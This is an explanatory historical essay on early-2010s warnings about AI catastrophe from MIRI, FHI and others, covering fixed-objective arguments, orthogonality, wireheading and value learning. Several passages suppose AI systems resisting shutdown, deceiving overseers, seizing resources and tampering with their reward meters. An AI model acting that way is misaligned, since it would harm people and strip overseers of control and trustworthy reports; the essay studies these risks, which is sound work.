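# Early 2010s warnings about AI failure from outside mainstream AI research, and how the field received them

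## Who issued the warnings, and the state of AI research at the time

Between about 2008 and 2014, a small group of writers and researchers argued that capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. They reasoned that a system pursuing a goal fixed in advance may do great harm in reaching it, and may gather resources, resist shutdown and deceive the people who oversee it along the way. Few of them belonged to mainstream AI research, meaning the university and company researchers who publish in the main AI and machine-learning conferences and journals. Most of the field ignored or rejected the warnings until about 2014, when some mainstream researchers began to take them up.

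Four of the main figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, worked at the Singularity Institute in California, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy were computer scientists with careers outside these institutes. All nine were in some sense outside mainstream AI research, though rarely in the same way. A third institution opened in Cambridge in 2012.

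### The ideas they started from

The worry was already half a century old. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned in the journal *Science* that a machine may act too fast for its users to interfere, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and people would soon fall far behind. Good wrote that it would be the last invention humanity need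 make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden et al. (2023), *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), describes a less famous sequel from 1970, in which Good explained that cutting the power might not work because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but nobody founded such an association for another two decades.

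The later writers put these worries into the language of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. An objective, or utility function, is the rule that scores outcomes and that a system acts to make as high as possible. A chess program's objective might give 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. An agent is a system that chooses actions in the world in order to reach a goal: a delivery robot that picks its own route is an agent, while a program that prints a map is not. An expected utility maximiser is an idealised agent that weighs the score of each possible outcome by its probability and always takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which

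EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

is largest. The sum runs over all outcomes *o*; P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(*o*) is its score. Suppose the robot scores 10 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one. The road gives it an 80% chance of arriving on time, hence an expected score of 8. A short cut through somebody's flower bed gives it 90%, hence 9. It takes the short cut. The flowers make no difference to the sum, because nobody put them in the score.

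Burden et al. point out that AI research at large, not just outsiders, was moving towards this model in the 2000s, treating systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The model fits reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise the numerical reward it expects to receive. But people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise anything, so a machine might reach human level without being an expected utility maximiser.

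Three further terms concern how capable a system is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks at about human level. A single system that could learn chess, draft a contract and plan a building site would qualify, but a program that could only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, so one system would outdo both the best physicists and the best negotiators at their own work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from machines designing better machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond human capabilities.

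Good's argument gives a reason to expect machines to design better successors, but it does not settle how rapidly they would do so, which depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. If the first such machine needs two years to design a better successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before, the total time never passes four years, however many generations follow. But if each improvement is enough harder to find than the last that every generation takes two years, progress is steady and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's "default scenario", as Burden et al. report it, was at the fast end: the first self-modifying AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate who debated the point with him in 2008, expected something slower and more gradual.

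### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, has no university degree. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The institute initially aimed to build advanced AI and turned to its dangers later, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when. Yudkowsky's subject was Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI designed to be reliably beneficial to people. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a contributor profile on Cato Unbound, lists his work as a long 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, and two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited.

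Yudkowsky was an outsider to the field. He held no academic post, had no formal training, and published mostly through his own institute and on blogs. His 2001 treatise used "supergoals" where others in the field would have said "final goals", and hardly cited the existing literature, a habit that even his colleague Muehlhauser found frustrating. Private donors funded the institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key funders from 2000 to 2012. Thiel, for example, gave $100,000 in February 2006. In 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

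His colleagues were not AI researchers by career either. Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, had made his name with a blog on atheism and the philosophy of religion. Salamon had trained in mathematics. Shulman, according to his profile on LessWrong, the group's discussion forum, had a philosophy degree from Harvard, had attended law school at New York University and had worked for a hedge fund and a law firm. These were respectable qualifications, but they would not have been enough to get a machine-learning paper accepted or to be invited to review one.

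For most of its first decade the institute made little effort to publish academically. Yudkowsky and several collaborators worked on technical problems from 2005 to 2007 but released almost none of that work, partly because they feared speeding up AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. This began to change around 2011. According to notes on the institute's plans in the files of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), Salamon and Shulman were looking for any academic outlet that would take the group's ideas, to "improve our prestige and engagement with the broader intellectual community". By March 2012 the institute had more peer-reviewed work due out that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser counted more than thirty research papers to date and promised to spend a much larger share of the institute's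 funds on research.

In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to give up its own name so that the public would not confuse the two. It announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013. Sources disagree about when the change happened, and Burden et al. date it to 2012. The institute chose a bland name because, according to MIRI (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

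### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom, by contrast, had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in his native Sweden, worked in computational neuroscience in London and taken a doctorate at the London School of Economics. He was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he met his patron, the information-technology entrepreneur James Martin, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million. FHI's share was enough to employ a few people for three years, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom.

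FHI was thus part of a leading university but outside AI research. It was also a poor fit for ordinary academic funding. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI had none of these at the start. In the early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first large project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement. It published forty journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's real interests. After it closed in 2024, the institute said that its topics had once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

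AI became central to FHI's work only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential) in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Dewey in 2012. Armstrong was a mathematician with an Oxford doctorate in geometry. Dewey had worked at Google, so at least one of the people issuing the warnings had experience inside a technology company.

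The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, had prominent founders, but none was an AI researcher. They were Huw Price, a professor of philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also funded the Singularity Institute. Rees evidently thought the risk worth a research centre even though he rejected prophecies of the singularity. In an earlier book, *Our Final Century*, he had placed their two best-known proponents, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and Burden et al. note that he compared their belief to the Christian doctrine of the Rapture.

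### Two computer scientists

Two of the outsiders, Omohundro and Yampolskiy, had expertise in computer science, so it is hard to define the group by a lack of expertise. Omohundro earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois, helped write a programming language for Thinking Machines' massively parallel computers, and did research on machine learning and computer vision. By 2008, when he published his main paper on the subject, he was running his own small company, Self-Aware Systems. Yampolskiy had a doctorate in computer science from the University at Buffalo and a faculty post at the University of Louisville, where he worked on computer security and on biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies or behaviour.

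Both men understood learning algorithms, but the topic they chose and the places where they published on it put them outside the mainstream. Yampolskiy, for example, could be an outsider when he wrote about confining a superintelligence, even though his work on identifying computer users was ordinary for his profession. "Outside mainstream AI research" is therefore best read as a description of a body of work. As a description of people, it fits Yudkowsky perfectly, Bostrom fairly well and Yampolskiy only some of the time.

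### Where the arguments appeared

None of the founding statements appeared at the leading machine-learning conferences. The closest they had to a regular technical venue was the AGI conference series, which began in 2008 for the minority of researchers who still aimed openly at human-level AI. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" appeared at the first meeting. Yudkowsky and Dewey had papers at the 2011 meeting in Mountain View, California, and FHI hosted the 2012 meeting in Oxford. The AGI community was on the edge of the field, so papers presented there mostly reached people who were already inclined to take AGI seriously.

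Philosophy journals were a second outlet. In 2010 David Chalmers, a prominent philosopher of mind, published a long analysis of the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later devoted an issue to the topic. *Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of AI, published two FHI papers in 2012, one by Bostrom on the goals of superintelligent agents and one by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on how to confine an AI that only answers questions. Much of the remaining work appeared in edited volumes, including Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, from the scientific publisher Springer.

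Much of the argument took place on mailing lists and blogs and at conferences, and never reached print. The most important of the early mailing lists was that of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part, and in 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In November 2006 FHI started the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote almost daily on reasoning, ethics and AI. LessWrong grew out of those posts. The Singularity Summits, which the Singularity Institute ran from 2006, addressed technologists, entrepreneurs and donors, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first one a coming-out party for transhumanism. A machine-learning researcher who encountered the warnings at all may well have done so alongside discussion of life extension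 and Kurzweil's confident prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045.

The people worried about superintelligence had some contact with AI researchers. An early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, and one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Oddly, the people worried about superintelligence hardly talked to the academics who seemed closest to them, the contributors to an existing but separate literature on "machine ethics", which dealt with how to make robots and programs of limited ability behave morally.

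### AI research around 2010

The systems that AI researchers were building in 2010 were narrow and looked nothing like an ultraintelligent machine. One program filtered spam, another recognised speech, another recommended films, and none could do the work of the others. Most relied on statistical learning. Instead of writing rules by hand, researchers collected examples labelled with the right answers and let an algorithm adjust a model until it made few mistakes on them. A spam filter, for example, learns that certain words turn up more often in junk mail, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weights when a new message arrives. Its objective, in the technical sense, is to make few errors, but it makes no plans and can only move messages to another folder.

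The field had also been embarrassed twice, when large promises attracted large sums and funders withdrew them after the results fell short. Researchers call these episodes "AI winters". The first began in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report to Britain's research funders, who cut their support for AI at most universities. The American defence research agency DARPA reduced its own spending at about the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. These proved brittle and expensive to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut back again. Afterwards many researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence" and used more modest names, such as machine learning or pattern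 recognition.

Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as progressing very fast, and that FHI was unusual in supposing it might transform the world in the not-too-distant future. In the 1990s, Bostrom had estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. His estimate covered only hardware and left open whether anybody would know what software to run on it.

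In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, a stack of many layers of simple computing units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training. It missed the right category on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Neural networks were decades old, and the main change was in the hardware, along with the supply of labelled pictures. Over the next few years the same approach spread to Atari games and the board game Go. The computing power used for the leading systems had doubled about every two years since 1960, but now it grew far faster. Burden et al. put the new doubling time at 3.4 months in their text and 5.7 months in a chart they reproduce from another study.

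Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper date from 2008, and Bostrom's article on the goals of superintelligent agents came out in the spring of 2012, some months before the ImageNet result. The three writers therefore had no powerful learning system to examine. They reasoned from the idealised agent with the score and the flower bed, and asked what it would do if it were very good at getting a high score.

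## The argument that a fixed objective leads to harm

The delivery robot drives through the flower bed because its score has no entry for flowers. The most basic of the outsiders' arguments is that small accident on a larger scale. Nobody in the group wrote it out as a proof, but their papers between them contain four premises:

1. A capable system pursues the objective that its builders gave it.
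2. Any objective that people can write down leaves out some of the things they value.
3. A strong optimiser sacrifices what the objective leaves out.
4. Greater intelligence does not by itself correct the objective.

If all four are true, a more capable system can do more harm than a less capable one with the same objective, even if nobody intends it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed as science fiction a "robot rebellion" in which AIs come to resent their low status much as an ape might. They were concerned about AIs that are indifferent to people rather than hostile.

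### What a capable system pursues

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky complained that people jump from what a future AI could do to what it will do. He called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without asking whether the machine would have any reason to bake them. Pessimists and optimists make the same mistake when they conclude that an AI will wipe out humanity or cure diseases just because it could.

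Yudkowsky's remedy was to ask what a system is aiming at. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, he cannot predict a stronger chess player's moves, since he would then be at least as strong himself, but he can predict who will win. This is also why builders give a system an objective instead of a list of instructions. A programmer who writes in specific moves gets a program that plays no better than the programmer. To get better play, the programmer has to write a search for winning moves without knowing what it will find, and so cannot check the moves beforehand for any that people would hate.

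Builders can be wrong, however, about which objective they have given. Yudkowsky separates two ways a well-meant project can fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders make what they intended, but it turns out to be the wrong thing. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but does not do what they think it does. He illustrates technical failure with a story in which US Army researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network then classified a hundred new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, but adds that such failures are a real concern for people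 who build neural networks.

Yudkowsky used the story against a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If so, a superintelligence built around it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

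In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of being "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth", and of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser that no smiley face would fool. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's example but a weaker one to the underlying worry, because a perfect recogniser of smiling people would still give the highest score to a population that a drug kept smiling. That would be a philosophical failure, which better pattern recognition would not prevent.

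The premise about pursuit must therefore be that a capable system pursues whatever objective its code and training contain, which may not be the one its builders intended. This is true by definition for an expected utility maximiser, but for other designs it is a guess about how they will behave. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no clear and separate utility function, so he uses a looser test. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The argument applies to systems that pass this test. A spam filter does not pass, and in 2010 few systems did outside narrow settings such as board games.

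### What a written objective leaves out

Yudkowsky illustrates philosophical failure with the example of communism. The first communists, he writes, were mostly idealists who expected their revolution to shorten working hours and make labourers happier. Suppose a programmer with the same hopes builds an AI to implement communism. The programmer has made communism the AI's goal, when it was meant to be a means to happiness. If the policy makes people miserable, the AI will find this out but have no reason to stop, because happiness is not its objective.

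He contrasts this with a mistake about facts. If Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, had lived before Copernicus and built a general AI, it might have started out believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. It could have corrected that belief if its programmers understood inference better than they understood astronomy, because a system built to learn revises its beliefs as evidence comes in. The objective is fixed in the sense that the system does not revise it in a comparable way unless somebody designs it to.

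Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued that writing the ends themselves, such as happiness, into the objective would not solve the problem, because what people care about does not reduce to one simple rule or a handful of them. They called this claim the complexity of value, and Yudkowsky's paper at the 2011 AGI conference, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, was about it. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* illustrates the claim with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. People often pursue several of these at once, but none seems to be merely a means to another, and nobody knows how to write even one of them as a short program that separates the valuable cases from the rest.

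A related claim is that value is fragile, so leaving out a single item can spoil the whole. An example on LessWrong is a future that respects every human value except novelty. Individuals might replay one optimal experience forever, and each replay would score very well.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also point out that the explicit moral values of human civilisation have changed over time, and that most people regard the change as progress. An AI programmed with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. But they do not conclude that an AI's values should simply be free to drift, since most random changes would be for the worse.

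The evidence for this thesis is mostly the length of Frankena's list and the failure of philosophers to shorten it. The LessWrong entry acknowledges that nobody can establish the thesis conclusively without first settling what moral claims mean. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, would reject it. But the larger argument requires only that the objective omit one important thing, and even a hedonist would have to define in code what pleasure is, and whose pleasure counts, in a way that excludes the drugged smile.

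### The factory and the town

The clearest statement of the premise about strong optimisers came fairly late, in a short online comment that Stuart Russell wrote in November 2014. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, would soon become the best-known mainstream researcher to take up the warnings. He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If one of those variables is something people care about, the solution may be highly undesirable.

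A small example shows the mechanism. A factory and a town share a water supply of 100 units. A controller decides how much the factory uses; call this amount *x*. Each unit of water yields one unit of output, and the controller's score is output and nothing else:

Score = *x*

The town gets the remaining 100 − *x* and needs 40. In Russell's terms, the factory's output and the town's water are two variables, and the objective depends only on the output.

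Suppose first that the controller is weak and schedules so clumsily that it can use at most 50. The town gets the other 50, which is more than enough, and the managers conclude that the controller is good and its objective sensible. Then they install a stronger controller with the same objective. It uses all 100, and the town gets nothing. The objective was just as bad before, but the first controller was too weak for anyone to notice.

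Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because the premise applies only to omitted variables that compete with the objective for something scarce or get in its way. The town suffers because it and the factory draw on the same water supply. If the town had its own well, the controller could run the factory at full capacity without affecting the town's water. The outsiders expected almost everything to compete with a very capable system's objective or get in its way, which is the subject of the argument about resources and shutdown.

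Now let the managers repair the score by adding a term for the town. Each unit of water that reaches the town, up to the 40 it needs, earns the controller *w* points:

Score = *x* + *w* × min(40, 100 − *x*)

Whether this helps depends on *w*. With *w* = 0.5, using all the water scores 100, while leaving 40 for the town scores 60 + 20 = 80. The controller still takes everything, because a unit of water is always worth more in the factory. The town is as dry as before, even though the managers have given its needs some weight. With *w* = 2, using everything still scores 100, but leaving 40 scores 60 + 80 = 140. The strong controller now uses exactly 60, and the town has what it needs.

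That is a real repair, and engineers make repairs of this kind all the time. But suppose a fishery downstream needs 10 units after the town has taken its 40. The weak controller left 50, which was enough for both. The repaired strong controller leaves 40, the town uses all of it, and the fish die. It also leaves no margin for a hot summer in which the town needs 45. The managers could add the fishery and the summer to the score, and then whatever comes next, but for each addition they must either anticipate the problem or see the damage and still be able to change the score. The second condition is easy to meet in an ordinary factory, where somebody notices the dead fish and calls an engineer. The catastrophic version of the argument requires a system powerful enough that people cannot change the score after they see the damage.

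A cap on the score would also work, though someone would have to know the safe limit. If that limit were 50 and the controller scored nothing for output beyond it, even a very strong controller would gain nothing by using more than 50 units of water. This is a good reason to treat the argument as one about open-ended objectives, where more is always better.

Bostrom's paperclip example, which he introduced in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, makes the same argument on the scale of the whole world. A superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclips and the factories that make them. People are destroyed in the process, as the fishery was. In the version in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the goal covers the agent's entire "future lightcone", meaning every place and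 time it could ever affect.

Bostrom's paperclip example is an illustration and would be implausible as a forecast, though readers have sometimes taken it for one. He chose a goal that is harmless in itself so that nobody could blame the result on a malicious purpose. The example also makes the argument look easier than it is, because its objective includes nothing but paperclips. Any real project would at least try to include more, and the dispute is about how much harm would remain after a serious attempt.

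### Tampering with the score

The strong controller produces real goods, but a controller could also get a high score by interfering with the measurement. If its score comes from a meter on the factory's output, it might change the meter to read one million and let the machines stand idle. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves.

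The two failures are easy to confuse because both end with a high score and unhappy managers. In the first, the score accurately measures the wrong thing. Output really is 100, but the town runs dry because the objective did not include it. In the second, the score no longer measures anything, and the town may even be better off if the factory upstream sits idle. Adding the town to the objective does not prevent tampering, because the controller can fake the town's meter too.

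Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the problem formally in a paper for the 2011 AGI conference. They imagined giving an idealised agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its observations before they reach it, and asked which kinds of agent would use it. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would, and so would agents built to reach a goal or predict their observations, because faked observations can make any of these tasks trivial. Only an agent that sought knowledge of its environment had reason to leave the box alone. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, argues that AIXI, a theoretical reward maximiser with unlimited computing power, would likewise arrange to observe good things instead of making them happen.

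Omohundro (2008) had predicted nearly the opposite, that almost all advanced systems would protect their measurement of utility from corruption. The two views are compatible if they concern different objectives. If the controller's objective is to produce goods, it predicts that tampering with the meter would leave the factory idle and yield zero goods, whatever the meter read. It therefore leaves the meter alone and may well guard it. If its objective is the reading itself, the same tampering scores a million.

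Builders would like to give the system an objective about the world, but this is hard with reinforcement learning because the system receives a reward signal instead. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that in the real world the method can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this is not a human goal. Later researchers found milder, related problems in working systems, which they called reward hacking.

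### Would intelligence correct the objective?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent wants for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. The thesis is a reply to the objection, which most people raise on first hearing the paperclip story, that such an intelligent machine would surely see that making nothing but paperclips is stupid. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

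Bostrom's argument relies heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He deliberately doesn't require the ends to be sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what makes an agent powerful.

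The same move lets Bostrom avoid an old dispute over whether beliefs alone can move anyone to act. David Hume held that they cannot do so without some desire. If he was right, no discovery about what is good could by itself change what a machine pursues. According to *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a LessWrong summary of Chalmers's 2010 article, if Hume was wrong and Immanuel Kant right, people would have less control over a superintelligence's values, but the more rational it was, the better those values would be. Bostrom replies that the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. If there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them to act, an agent might still be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

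Bostrom hedged the thesis in several ways that its critics and some of its admirers overlooked. He allows that a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, including one that respects human beings. Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

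His neatest argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. If somebody could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would query the oracle about what would happen if it took each available action, then take the one that best served its goal. The combined system would pursue that goal with superhuman intelligence. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that accurate oracles are possible, or explain why nobody could ever connect one to such an AI.

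The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that intelligent agents with terrible goals could exist, not that anyone is likely to build one. On that question, Oxford colleagues Bostrom and Armstrong lean in different directions. Bostrom says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Armstrong expects that the first human-level AIs could have most human goals, since people understand those best. Neither offers much evidence. Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in the AGI community, also stressed the difference between what is possible and what is likely in his criticisms. Armstrong himself says that the thesis is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

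### Ethics as an attractor

Some AGI researchers thought that it very nearly does. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that certain moralities are attractors in the space of moral systems, meaning that systems tend towards them from many starting points. According to Armstrong's account of the paper, any AI that begins with certain mild constraints will tend towards one of these moralities. András Kornai had a similar hope, but he drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who had argued that every agent is committed, merely by being an agent, to respecting the freedom and well-being of other agents.

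Armstrong accepts that an agent living among others of similar strength usually does better by cooperating, whatever it wants. But such cooperation is an instrumental goal, and he points out that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purpose. A superintelligence living among humans might soon reach that point.

He also argues that if convergence is inevitable, builders with an immoral goal must always fail to stop their superintelligence from becoming moral, even if they know this is supposed to happen and do everything they can to prevent it. An AI that improves itself step by step must also fail every time it tries to keep its original goal. And if goals do drift from what the builders intended, he sees no reason why they should converge rather than drift in different directions.

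All this counts strongly against the claim that every intelligent system must become ethical. It counts less strongly against Waser's version, because a system that starts with mild constraints has builders trying to help it rather than villains trying to stop it. But that version relies on the constraints to make the system ethical, and somebody has to build them into the machine, which is the problem the outsiders said needed solving.

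### Understanding what people meant

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AGI researcher, made a sharper objection in essays from 2012 and 2014. He criticized a scenario in which people tell a superintelligence to make them happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore found this incoherent. He argued that a system that understands people well enough to overpower them must also understand that "make us happy" did not mean this, that its plan conflicts with nearly everything it knows about human happiness, and that its programmers make mistakes. A system able to ignore such an obvious contradiction would, he argued, make similar errors everywhere else and so be too stupid to be dangerous.

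Yudkowsky had addressed an earlier form of this idea in 2008. He wrote that the code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to read the code, notice the error and hand it back, as people imagine. Rob Bensinger's 2013 reply on LessWrong gave the answer in its title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

The factory controller illustrates the reply. Suppose the strong controller, in its original form, understood its managers perfectly. It could predict that they would be horrified if the town ran dry, and that they would have written a different score if they had thought for another minute. It would still use 100, because using 100 scores 100 and using 60 scores 60, and nothing it knows about the managers changes either number. It can believe without contradiction that the managers did not mean this and that it scores 100, since the first belief is about people and the second is about the score.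 By contrast, it would have a reason to correct a false belief about the water supply, because that belief would lower its score.

Understanding an intention, then, is different from being moved by it. Con artists understand their victims very well.

Loosemore's objection still has force, because the reply assumes a design in which the objective is a formula kept separate from the system's understanding of the world. Loosemore had in mind a machine that balances many weak constraints against one another, so that no single formula can overrule the rest. If a system gets its goal by interpreting an instruction, its grasp of what people mean helps determine what it does, and better understanding could make it safer. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different kinds of machine, neither of which existed in 2014 at anything like the level of ability under discussion.

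Yudkowsky did not think such a design was impossible. Programmers have an old joke about an instruction called "Do What I Mean", which would make a computer carry out the intention behind faulty code. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of his chapter, Yudkowsky calls building it "a major, nontrivial technical challenge". It could also go wrong, as other fixed objectives can. If the builders defined it as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might alter the programmers' brains until they were perfectly satisfied.

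### Learning the objective

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking questions or even scanning brains, instead of starting with a fixed set of commands that had sounded like good ideas at the time. Dewey gave the suggestion a mathematical form the following year. His "value learner" does not begin with a single utility function. It begins with many candidates and a probability for each, and it revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. When it considers an action *a*, it works out

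V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(*U* | *h*) × U(*h*)

The first sum runs over the possible histories *h*, meaning everything the agent might do and observe. The second runs over the candidate utility functions *U*, each weighted by its probability given that history. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The right objective depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, and the drone changes its objective when it finds out.

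In the water example, the controller now has two candidate objectives, each with a probability of one half. Under the first, only output matters. The second also counts output, but subtracts 1,000 points if the town is left with less than 40. Using all the water is worth 100 if the first is right and −900 if the second is, for an average of −400. Using 60 is worth 60 either way. The controller therefore leaves the town its water, even though it is uncertain whether anyone wants that.

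A machine that is uncertain about its objective also has a reason to ask. If it can find out the truth before acting, it will use 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80, so asking is worth 20 points to it. A maximiser with a fixed objective would not give up any water for the answer.

The fishery appears in neither candidate, so the controller still leaves exactly 40 and the fish still die. Dewey's ideal agent avoids this by considering every possible utility function, as the Alignment Forum's summary of the proposal explains, but no real computer could do that. His agent also relies on its designers to specify what counts as evidence about the true utility function, and they may get this wrong, as they may an objective.

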